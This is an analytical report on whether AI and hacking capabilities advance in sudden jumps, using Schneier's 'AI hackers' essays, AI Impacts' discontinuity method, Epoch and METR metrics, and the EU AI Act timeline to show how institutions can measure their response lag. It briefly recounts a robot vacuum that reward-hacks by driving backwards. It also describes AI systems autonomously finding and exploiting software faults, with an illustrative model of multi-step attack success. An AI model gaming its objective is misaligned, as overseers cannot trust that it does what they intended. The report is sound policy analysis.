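# Sudden jumps in AI capability and how institutions can prepare for them

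## The claim that AI and hacking advance in jumps

A capability jump is a large rise in what AI systems or attackers can do, within a time too short for the affected institutions to adjust. Whether AI advances this way matters to public agencies, companies and network operators because most institutions take months or years to change. A tax authority that can handle a year's worth of new avoidance schemes as they appear could be overwhelmed if they all arrived in one week, even if none were cleverer than before. Writers who expect jumps usually recommend prepared capacity, which means the staff, money, legal powers, tools and agreements that an institution sets up before it needs them.

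Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist who lectures on public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, made the argument in a 2021 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center and in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). He expects AI systems to find loopholes in many kinds of rules faster than the people responsible can close them. He thinks nobody can predict when this will start, so societies should build the means of responding beforehand.

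### Hacks and patches

Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. A hacker in this sense follows the rules but defeats their purpose, which is why Schneier distinguishes hacking from cheating. He admits that the definition is subjective because it depends on what the designers intended. The system can be a computer program, a tax code, a financial market or a sport.

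Schneier's software example is the theft of data from Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. All programs contain bugs, most of them harmless. A bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose and benefit from is called a vulnerability. By his account, the Chinese military used a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a software package, to break into Equifax in March 2017. Equifax had built a web portal for consumer complaints with the package. The intruders moved from the portal to other parts of the network and collected usernames and passwords. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

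In the tax example, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a multinational company assigns its intellectual property to subsidiaries abroad, then uses Irish and Dutch companies to move profits to places with little or no tax. The fault comes from the way several countries' laws interact rather than from any single country's law, much as many software faults come from the interaction of components that each work properly alone.

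A patch closes a hack by correcting software code or changing a rule. For a tax loophole, the patch may be an amendment, a court decision or a ruling by the tax authority, and Schneier thinks these come far too slowly. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Schneier on Security, he contrasts the days a software vendor takes to issue a patch with the years a country takes to patch its tax code. His example is carried interest, an American tax break for investment managers that has survived for decades although several administrations tried to end it.

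Some of his other examples point the other way. When Congress capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, taxpayers tried to escape the cap by paying their 2018 bills in 2017. Before the year was out, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, ruled that in most cases this would not work. Schneier tells Berghel in *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)* that airlines closed off "mileage runs", cheap flights that people took only to collect points. In *The Big Idea*, a short piece about his book, he mentions a six-wheeled racing car that was legal until a 1983 rule banned it. In each case one body could change the rule and wanted to. Carried interest, by contrast, has well-funded defenders who can lobby the legislature that decides. So the speed of a patch seems to depend less on whether the rules are computer code than on who controls them and what that body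 wants.

The owner may also decide to leave a hack alone. According to *Prepare for AI Hackers* (Oberhaus, 2023), a profile of Schneier in *Harvard Magazine*, dunking in basketball and the bank certificate of deposit both began as hacks. Even a system that can change its rules quickly needs a person with the standing to judge which hacks do harm.

### The organisations behind a software patch

An institutional ecosystem is the set of organisations that together find, report, decide on and repair a problem, and the links between them. Software security has an unusually complete one. The term is not Schneier's, but his contrast between software and tax law depends on the same organisations.

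Fixing a software fault starts with a finder, who may be an independent researcher, a security company or, increasingly, someone running an AI system. The finder confirms that the fault is real and reports it. If the fault affects many products, or the finder doesn't know whom to tell, a disclosure coordinator passes the report to the right people and agrees a date before which nobody publishes the details. The vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the code, writes and tests a patch. A distributor, such as the maker of an operating system that bundles components from hundreds of other projects, then delivers the patch to the machines that need it. Finally, the user has to install the patch or allow it to install itself.

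The last step in the chain is often weak, because many users never install the patches they receive. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) also points to household devices and industrial equipment that rarely get updates or that nobody can easily modify. Still, someone is responsible for each step, and the steps connect.

Most social systems have no such chain, or only pieces of it. In tax law, the finders are attorneys and accountants, who sell a loophole to clients and earn more the longer the authorities overlook it. They and their clients want to keep the scheme secret, so nothing like a disclosure date exists. The vendor is also hard to identify. Schneier asks whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should make the repair, and the answer differs from one loophole to the next. Lobbyists sometimes write the fault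 into the law on purpose, which Schneier compares to a programmer planting a back door. An institution that wants to speed up its patches therefore has to check first that every link exists, because drafting amendments faster does little if the authority never hears of the loophole.

### What machines change about hacking

Schneier complains that existing safeguards date from when all hackers were human and suit the pace at which humans find hacks. He says AI changes the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of hacking. The 2021 essay lists only the first three, and he adds sophistication in his writing about the 2023 book.

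Speed is the time it takes to find and use a hack. His precedent is high-frequency trading. People have long bought and sold shares, but once computers did it faster than any person could, trading changed in ways that the designers of early markets had not foreseen. Scale is quantity. DoNotPay, an automated service, helped drivers overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York, with challenges that a patient driver could have written by hand. Scope is the range of activities that a hack can affect, and it grows as officials and companies use AI in decisions about bail, loans and job applications.

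Sophistication concerns the kind of hack that AI systems find, since they search among solutions that people would not consider. Schneier gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop hitting the furniture, and trained it with a reward for not touching its front bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. Schneier considers such accidental hacks more dangerous than deliberate ones, because the people in charge may never learn that one has happened, and patching cannot start until somebody notices the fault.

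Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in October 2025, adds that an AI system needs to excel in only one of the four dimensions to be useful to an attacker. This makes attacks harder for institutions to defend against, because the dimensions call for different remedies. A tax office that can close a loophole within a week has dealt with speed, but it will still fail if four hundred loopholes arrive together or if its staff cannot understand the loophole they need to close.

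Summaries of the argument tend to omit the 2021 essay's point that an AI system can search for hacks only if it has the rules in a form it can process, a goal, and some feedback on its performance. Schneier therefore expected AI to hack financial systems first and thought that the ambiguity of most human rules would protect them for some time. His May 2026 *Mythos* essay, written while AI systems were finding large numbers of software faults, extends the warning to environmental and food-safety rules, and to complex regulation generally. He offers no documented case of an AI system finding a valuable new tax loophole. He says he is confident that investment banks are secretly looking for them, but this is a guess, though a plausible one.

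### Why Schneier expects surprise

Faster and more numerous hacks would strain institutions even if they came on a predictable schedule, and Schneier (2021) thinks they will not. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the magazine version of his essay, calls advances in AI "discontinuous and counterintuitive". Tasks that look easy turn out to be hard, and vice versa, and people learn which is which only when the breakthrough comes.

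His evidence comes from the board game Go. When he was a student in the early 1980s, his teachers said that a computer would never master it because it had too many possible moves. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Schneier told Oberhaus this showed that AI "doesn't progress linearly in ways you can nicely predict."

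Schneier's Go example shows that well-informed people made a bad forecast, but not that the ability of Go programs jumped. Three decades passed between the forecast and the match, and he gives no measurements from that period. He even says that most of the improvement came from more computing power, which people can measure and plot.

Schneier's account is consistent with either a discontinuity or a threshold effect. A discontinuity is a rise well above what extrapolating the past trend predicts, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. A threshold effect is a sudden change in consequences when a smoothly improving ability passes the level a task requires. A program slightly weaker than Lee Sedol would probably lose the match and one slightly stronger would probably win it, so a small and foreseeable gain could have produced the whole shock of 2016.

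His second example fits the threshold effect better. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. The contest was a version of Capture the Flag, a game in which teams of hackers defend their own computers while attacking everyone else's, but here the players were machines with no human help. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records more than 100 teams at the start and seven in the final, which ran on an isolated network that DARPA had built for it. Each machine had to find vulnerabilities in new software that no competitor could have studied beforehand, exploit them against the others and patch its own copy.

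The final lasted 96 rounds and, based on the timings in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, took a little over nine hours. The prizes totalled nearly $4 million. Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reported that one team found a vulnerability the organisers had not intended. Mayhem, a system by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) announced that it would be the first machine to enter the Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker convention then meeting in the same city. Mayhem played against human teams in that tournament and came last.

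In 2016, machines could carry out the whole cycle of finding, exploiting and repairing faults in a specially built setting, but good human teams still beat the best of them. In 2021, Schneier reasoned from a steady trend. He expected the machines to improve every year while humans stayed roughly where they were, so the machines would eventually win routinely. He guessed that this would take less than a decade.

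Events have moved at least that fast. In the summer of 2025, according to Schneier's essay with Adkins and Evron, the seven teams in a later DARPA contest found 54 vulnerabilities with four hours of computing. XBOW, an AI company, reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities to companies, after submitting more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. That total is better evidence of scale than of sophistication. But weak results in 2016 and strong ones in 2025 are consistent with steady progress as well as with a jump, and in April 2026 Schneier himself called the newest model an incremental step.

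If the danger is a threshold, an institution's staff can track how far current machines are from the level that would cause harm, and roughly guess when they will reach it. Such tracking doesn't help much against a true discontinuity, so the institution must be ready all the time.

### Three claims and what would refute them

Schneier presents his argument as one piece, but it contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

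The first claim is that capabilities jump, meaning that they rise too fast for institutions to adjust. Judging whether a jump happened by whether institutions coped would assume the answer to the next question. The fair test compares two times that can be measured beforehand: how long the capability took to go from marginal to seriously useful, and how long the institution's ordinary procedure takes, say from the first report of a loophole to an amendment in force. The claim fails if the first time is longer than the second across a reasonable number of cases, not just the famous ones. The stronger claim, that progress is discontinuous, is easier to refute, because it fails if people who extrapolated earlier measurements predicted roughly the right level and date.

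The second claim is that slow rule-making fails against jumps. This may not always hold, because older laws can already cover the new harm. Fraud remains a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and the IRS dealt with prepaid property taxes under powers it already had. Attackers may also be slow to adopt a new capability. Jumps during which the rules changed at their usual pace and the harm stayed small would refute the claim. To support it, one would need to show that harm occurred before the rules changed and that the new rules then stopped that kind of harm, not just that a law was outdated.

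The third claim is that institutions prepared in advance can absorb a jump, and Schneier argues it least. He calls for resilient governing structures that respond quickly, and told Oberhaus that they would have to be fast, inclusive, transparent and agile. He describes building them as a hard problem beyond the scope of his essay. Defenders can use the same tools, he notes, for instance to search a draft tax law for loopholes before it passes, and he expects this to favour the defence in the long run. The danger lies in the transition, while flawed old code and laws remain in force, so preparation would have to work during that period.

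The claim can be tested by comparing prepared and unprepared institutions that face the same jump. If the prepared ones don't protect people sooner or suffer less harm, the claim is wrong. One well-prepared agency avoiding harm proves little, since the threat may have been small. Preparation can also fail because it is too specific. An agency that drilled thoroughly for the last attack may have no defense against the next one.

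What an institution should do depends on which of the claims are true. If capabilities rise steadily, better forecasting and somewhat quicker ordinary procedures may be all it needs, and standing emergency arrangements would be a poor use of money. If capabilities do jump and slow rules fail to handle the jumps, but preparation does not help, the only remedy left is to delay the capability or its spread, which most institutions cannot do.

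## Judging whether a capability has jumped

Judging whether AI progress is discontinuous requires a measured quantity, a record of its earlier values and a rule for extending that record forward. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, devised such a rule for its history of technological leaps, and it is simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet.

### Converting a leap into years

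AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with the choice of a metric, such as the size of the largest ship. The researcher collects record values over time and decides whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, which grows by a constant percentage each year. The earlier rate is the average between the start of that trend and the last point before the suspected leap. Dividing the leap by this rate turns it into years of progress, and subtracting the years that actually passed leaves the discontinuity:

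discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings instead of raw units.

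Because of the subtraction, the formula doesn't count catching up with expected progress. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in one day, the formula gives zero, but an agency would still have to cope with the sudden change.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, happened at once. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It also calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. When the record is short or noisy, the next point is hard to predict, so a point far from the trend line is not very surprising.

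The result depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to past progress. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in, fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the same ship was 11 or 13 years early. The choice of metric matters as much. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in the power of explosives over 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once with the first nuclear weapons, equal to some 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. When AI Impacts looked at explosive power per dollar, it found no clear leap.

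### Leaps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the group's findings on 37 technological trends (its final tables count 38). Ten events caused large robust discontinuities, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. Another five caused robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the background was so unclear that Grace did not think them remarkable.

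Nearly a third of the trends contained at least one large robust discontinuity. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to AI, because the researchers went looking for sudden progress. They asked the public for examples, offered a bounty for them and searched the web for graphs with abrupt rises. About fifty of the ninety or so suggestions remained wholly or partly unexamined. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, therefore treats the frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, large robust discontinuities occurred only about once per thousand years of each trend.

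Famous inventions did not always cause sudden jumps. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because deaths were already falling fast. The cotton gin probably advanced cotton ginning by 10 to 25 years, though the data are poor. An institution that judges jumps by how much people talk about them will therefore see some that didn't happen and miss some that did.

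Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is often the start of a faster trend, and it would be sensible to respond to one by also shortening every later deadline.

AI Impacts doubts that AI will produce a large discontinuity. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It found no argument strong enough to raise the chance of a leap much above the very low base rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open. It wrote this when it had verified only about five cases in the historical study, and Grace said afterwards that discontinuities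 were more common than she had thought. The doubt therefore now rests less on the base rate and more on the weakness of the arguments that AI is an exception. The study has little direct evidence on AI. It covers only the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image-recognition contest, neither of which contained a leap of ten years.

One of those arguments, that smooth technical progress can make an ability suddenly more valuable once it crosses a threshold, matters a great deal for hacking. AI Impacts replies that people who foresee the gain will spend money to reach the threshold early, until the cost offsets most of the benefit. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed. Makers would pay up to nearly a hundred times more to build it, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. But this assumes that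 whoever gains from crossing the threshold also pays for it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model spends the money to serve its ordinary customers, and an attacker then gets the new ability for the price of a subscription.

### The step of September 2024

Few AI metrics have a long enough record for this procedure. Most tests saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test's scores can no longer be used to distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assigns each model a single number for capability and each test a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. Models that took different tests can then be compared,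 as long as enough tests overlap. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best candidate for a discontinuity on this index is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.00 on 20 June 2024 and o1-preview at 135.77 on 12 September, a rise of 5.77 points in 84 days (0.23 years). How many years of progress this represents depends on how fast scores were rising before.

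| Earlier trend | Points per year | Years of progress in the step | Excess after subtracting 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 years |
| Epoch AI's rate before April 2024 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 years |
| Average from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 years |

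The 3.0 figure comes closest to AI Impacts' own method, which gives 1.4 years instead of 1.7 when applied to the slightly different scores in an earlier Epoch AI table. The 6 figure is less suitable here because Epoch fitted that line partly to models released after September 2024, so nobody could have used it at the time. The 8 figure comes from Epoch's extension of the index back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The 11.4 figure rests on less than four months of data, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Taken together, these estimates suggest that o1-preview came between half a year and a year and a half early.

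The score itself is just as uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3. At 6 points a year, the excess is less than two months at the bottom of that range and about 1.3 years at the top.

The step is too small to count by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump to equal at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. That standard suits technologies that improve more slowly than AI, such as pyramids and steamships. In June 2026 the highest score in Epoch's table was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If all the progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to that score had arrived in a single day in June 2024, it would have equaled about five and a half years of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, which is too little for AI Impacts to call even a moderate jump. Because AI improves so quickly, an institution needs to measure jumps in months of progress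 and set its own minimum.

### A break, a steep trend and a short time

The 2024 step also began a faster trend, as Grace's observation would suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well the curves predicted later results. On three of four metrics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The date is also uncertain, because Epoch's other analysis puts the acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

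Progress did not accelerate on the fourth metric, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. But WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. Epoch also warns that the other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by trial and error on a huge scale. A tax authority therefore shouldn't assume the same acceleration in legal argument, but a network operator probably should assume it for break-ins, because it is clear when an attack program has worked.

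Progress can be fast without jumping. Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen almost linearly, by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it gains as much every five months as it did with o1-preview. None of these later gains is a discontinuity, and anyone who extended the trend in early 2025 could have predicted most of them.

Institutions care about how much time they have to respond, whether or not the trend has broken. At the current rate, a procedure that takes two years covers 28 points of progress, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best models of spring 2026. In this report's terms, that can be a capability jump even if the data show no discontinuity. In a headline or ministerial briefing, "jump" may refer to a break in the trend, a steep trend or a short deadline, and only a break in the trend is a problem for forecasters.

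### How steady improvement produces sudden effects

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record for passenger ships, a jump equal to roughly 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they had no effect on the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, when all those gains in speed appeared in it at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. She also argues that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could plausibly have forecast the jump that missiles made.

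Tasks with many steps have thresholds of their own. Imagine an attack on a computer network that requires 32 steps in a row, each of which must succeed, and suppose the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the chance of success at a single step multiplied by itself 32 times:

- at 80% per step, 0.1%
- at 90% per step, 3%
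- at 95% per step, 19%
- at 98% per step, 52%

When an attack takes many steps, raising the success rate of the attacker's tool on each step from 90% to 98% can take it from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only eight percentage points.

This illustration doesn't model any real attack. Real steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can hold up the rest. If the tool can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72%. Even without retrying steps, an attacker with a 90% success rate per step has about an even chance of at least one success across twenty similar targets. Retries lower the success rate needed per step, while alert defenders raise it by making failed attempts riskier. An organisation that tests only whether current AI systems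 can complete an attack will get almost no warning until shortly before they can.

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the improvement became gradual.

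Schaeffer and colleagues make the stronger case on forecasting, because partial credit reveals progress that strict scoring hides. Strict scoring may still be the right way to judge consequences, since a break-in that fails at the last step gives the attacker no access, even if the first 31 steps succeeded.

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a limit of partial credit. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improves smoothly and is easy to extrapolate, but nobody knows beforehand which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill. A forecaster can therefore know exactly when perplexity will reach a given level without knowing what the model will be able to do at that point. This objection is strong against general measures but weaker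 against a test built from the steps of the harmful task itself, where the required level is at least roughly known.

### Releases and test conditions

Charts of AI progress plot models by release date, which companies choose. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, its capabilities will appear to jump in July because the public gains access then, although the company's own staff saw more gradual progress. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay adds 7 points to the apparent step, which is more than o1-preview's entire step.

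Knowing that a new model has taken the lead is even less useful for judging the size of an advance. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that no later model has led for more than a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, far inside the margin of error. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch repeated its test for acceleration on daily values interpolated between releases, and the main findings held.

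A change in test conditions can also make a score jump. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model receives the task and sends its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. If an old score and a new score come from different harnesses, the difference between them will include the effect of the harness.

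### The evidence from 2026

Even with the harness held constant, ARC-AGI-3 showed the most dramatic gains of the year. When the foundation launched the test in March, the best model available scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, less than six months after the launch.

AI Impacts' procedure is little help in judging this rise, because it requires at least two earlier points for comparison. That excludes the July result and leaves the September result with a trend of only two points. A percentage score also exaggerates the speed of progress in the middle of its range. Models can improve for years while their scores stay at the bottom, then pass most of the test quickly, as in the 32-step example. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models overcame a particular barrier quickly, and that anyone who had planned around a score of half a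 percent had less than half a year to change the plan.

The index moved much less over the same period. The record stood at 158.6 in early March, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the new model at 167. The trend of 14 points a year predicts about 165.5 by then. So the model that took ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 63% was only five or six weeks ahead of the trend on the broader measure, which is well within the usual uncertainty. The index may miss a leap in one skill, because it averages that leap with slow progress in others on a single scale, which its designers chose mainly for simplicity. But it shows no detectable departure from the trend in general capability in 2026.

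METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a more intuitive unit called the time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model succeeds at tasks of that length 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter horizon that requires 80% success. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year without any break in the trend.

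The measure is starting to fail for the most capable models. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice, which cut recent values by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. The more serious problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software faults caused alarm in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model tested a month or two later should reach 16 or 17 hours, so the reported figure fits the trend. But that figure is a minimum, and METR would have reported the same one if the true horizon were 60 hours.

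AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a practice network for rehearsing attacks, using a 32-step scenario. The illustration above takes its number of steps from this scenario. The number of steps a model completes in each run shows how close it is to the threshold, and the share of runs it finishes shows whether it has crossed that threshold. The results apply to a real network only to the extent that the practice network's defences resemble the real ones.

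Schneier's view of Mythos fits the steady measures better than it fits his earlier writing. In a Schneier on Security essay on what Mythos means for cybersecurity, he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan call the model "a real but incremental step", one of many, and say it had been clear for some time that such a capability was coming. At least for software, that is hard to reconcile with his 2021 claim that AI advances discontinuously.

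The newer essay replaces surprise with shifting baseline syndrome, the habit of comparing each change only with the state just before it and so missing the size of the whole. Its two authors say that models from a month or a year earlier might have found the same faults as Mythos, but models from five years earlier could not. This seems to be the sounder argument, because it doesn't require a break in the trend. It also explains how institutions come to be unprepared for something that was visible in advance, since the change at every step looked too small to act on. Incremental progress is therefore a poor reason for calm. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, so the effects were sudden even if the model was an incremental advance.

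Neither METR's capped figure nor the authors' judgement shows how far ahead of trend Mythos was at finding software faults in particular. Measuring that would require testing a series of earlier models on the same code under the same conditions.

### What an institution should measure

General indices are useful for tracking how fast the field is moving, but for little else. An institution should choose a task that would hurt it if a model could do it, and turn that task into a fixed test. A network operator could test whether a model can break into a copy of part of its network. A tax authority could give a model the text of a tax law from before an amendment and count how many of the since-closed loopholes it finds. Loopholes that the authority closed quietly are best, because the model's training data may describe the famous ones.

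The institution should test each important new model under the same conditions, with the same harness, number of attempts and budget. A second run with the best available tools gives a rough idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. When the tools change, the institution should retest the older models so that the results remain comparable. For every run, it should record the steps completed, the full successes and the cost of each attempt, since a 3% success rate means something quite different at $5 per attempt than at $50,000.

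Once it has results from three or four models, the institution can estimate the rate of improvement and project when the task will become practical for an attacker. It should use at least two defensible slopes and record the full range of dates, because the choice of slope alone changes the o1-preview example by a factor of three. It should also compare the newest model with one from two or three years earlier, to guard against the shifting baseline. A result well outside the range is evidence of a discontinuity. Because leaps have often started faster trends, it is also a reason to recalculate every later date.

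## Measuring how long institutions take to respond

An estimate of when attackers will be able to carry out a harmful task is most useful when compared with the date by which the institution could have protection working. The response lag is the time from a capability's first appearance to when protection against it works in practice. An institution can calculate its own lag from records it already keeps if it divides the lag into steps.

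### Six steps and their records

First, someone in the institution has to learn that the capability exists and work out whom it threatens. Someone with enough authority then chooses a response, which may need a new law, a budget or a signature. Finally, the institution has to carry out the response and get it to the people or machines at risk.

| Step | It ends when | Where to find the date |
|---|---|---|
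| Detecting | someone in the institution knows of the capability | e-mails, tickets, incident reports |
| Understanding | a written assessment names who is exposed and how badly | memos, test results |
| Deciding | a person with the standing to choose picks a response | minutes, ministers' notes |
| Obtaining authority | a law, budget or approval permits the response | official journal, signed approvals |
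| Carrying out | the measure starts to operate | hiring records, release notes, served orders |
| Reaching those exposed | most people or machines at risk have protection | installation counts, inspections, surveys |

The starting date is often the hardest to find. For a software fault it may be the first known attack, and for an AI model it is usually the release date. The later dates should come from documents written at the time, since people tend to remember meetings but forget how long passed between them. For the last step, the institution should record both when half of those exposed had protection and when nine-tenths did, because a patch may reach half the machines in a week and take another year to reach most of the rest.

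Five or six past cases give a rough median for each step. The longest step isn't always the best one to shorten, because steps can overlap. If a ministry drafts a regulation in eight months while a standards body takes fourteen months to write the technical specification, faster drafting would not bring the protection into effect any sooner. A better measure of a step's importance is how much sooner the protection would have taken effect if that step had taken no time. Records should also separate working time from waiting time. An approval that takes ten weeks may involve only two hours of reading, in which case more frequent meetings would help more than extra staff.

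### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and we can time most of these steps from its public record. The European Commission proposes EU laws, then the Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position before negotiating a common text. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

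| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal (21 April 2021) to Council's position | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
| to Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | 190 |
| to political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 178 |
| to entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 236 |
| to duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 366 |
| to the start of enforcement for those models | 2 August 2026 | 365 |

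The EU AI Act took 1,198 days, just under 40 months, to go from proposal to entry into force. About half of that time passed before the Council adopted a position. The shortest stage in the table ended with three days of talks in December 2023.

The total time from proposal to enforcement is 1,929 days, or five years and three months, and slightly more than half of it came after the negotiators had agreed on the content. Some of the time after the agreement went on formalities. In March 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, expected the law to be published in May, after a legal and linguistic check. It was published on 12 July, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a page on the law's history. The EU deliberately left two years between entry into force and enforcement, so that companies had time to comply and it could set up the bodies that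 would supervise them. An institution that wants a shorter lag has to decide how much of such a grace period it can give up.

The proposal date is also the wrong starting point for measuring the response to general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 text had no separate rules for them. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too soon to have been a response to it. Parliament's June 2023 position included layered rules for such systems and their underlying models. Enforceable duties came about 44 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with 63 months after the proposal. The response to ChatGPT took less time because legislators could add the new subject to a bill already in progress. If the capability first appeared with GPT-3 in 2020, the response took six years.

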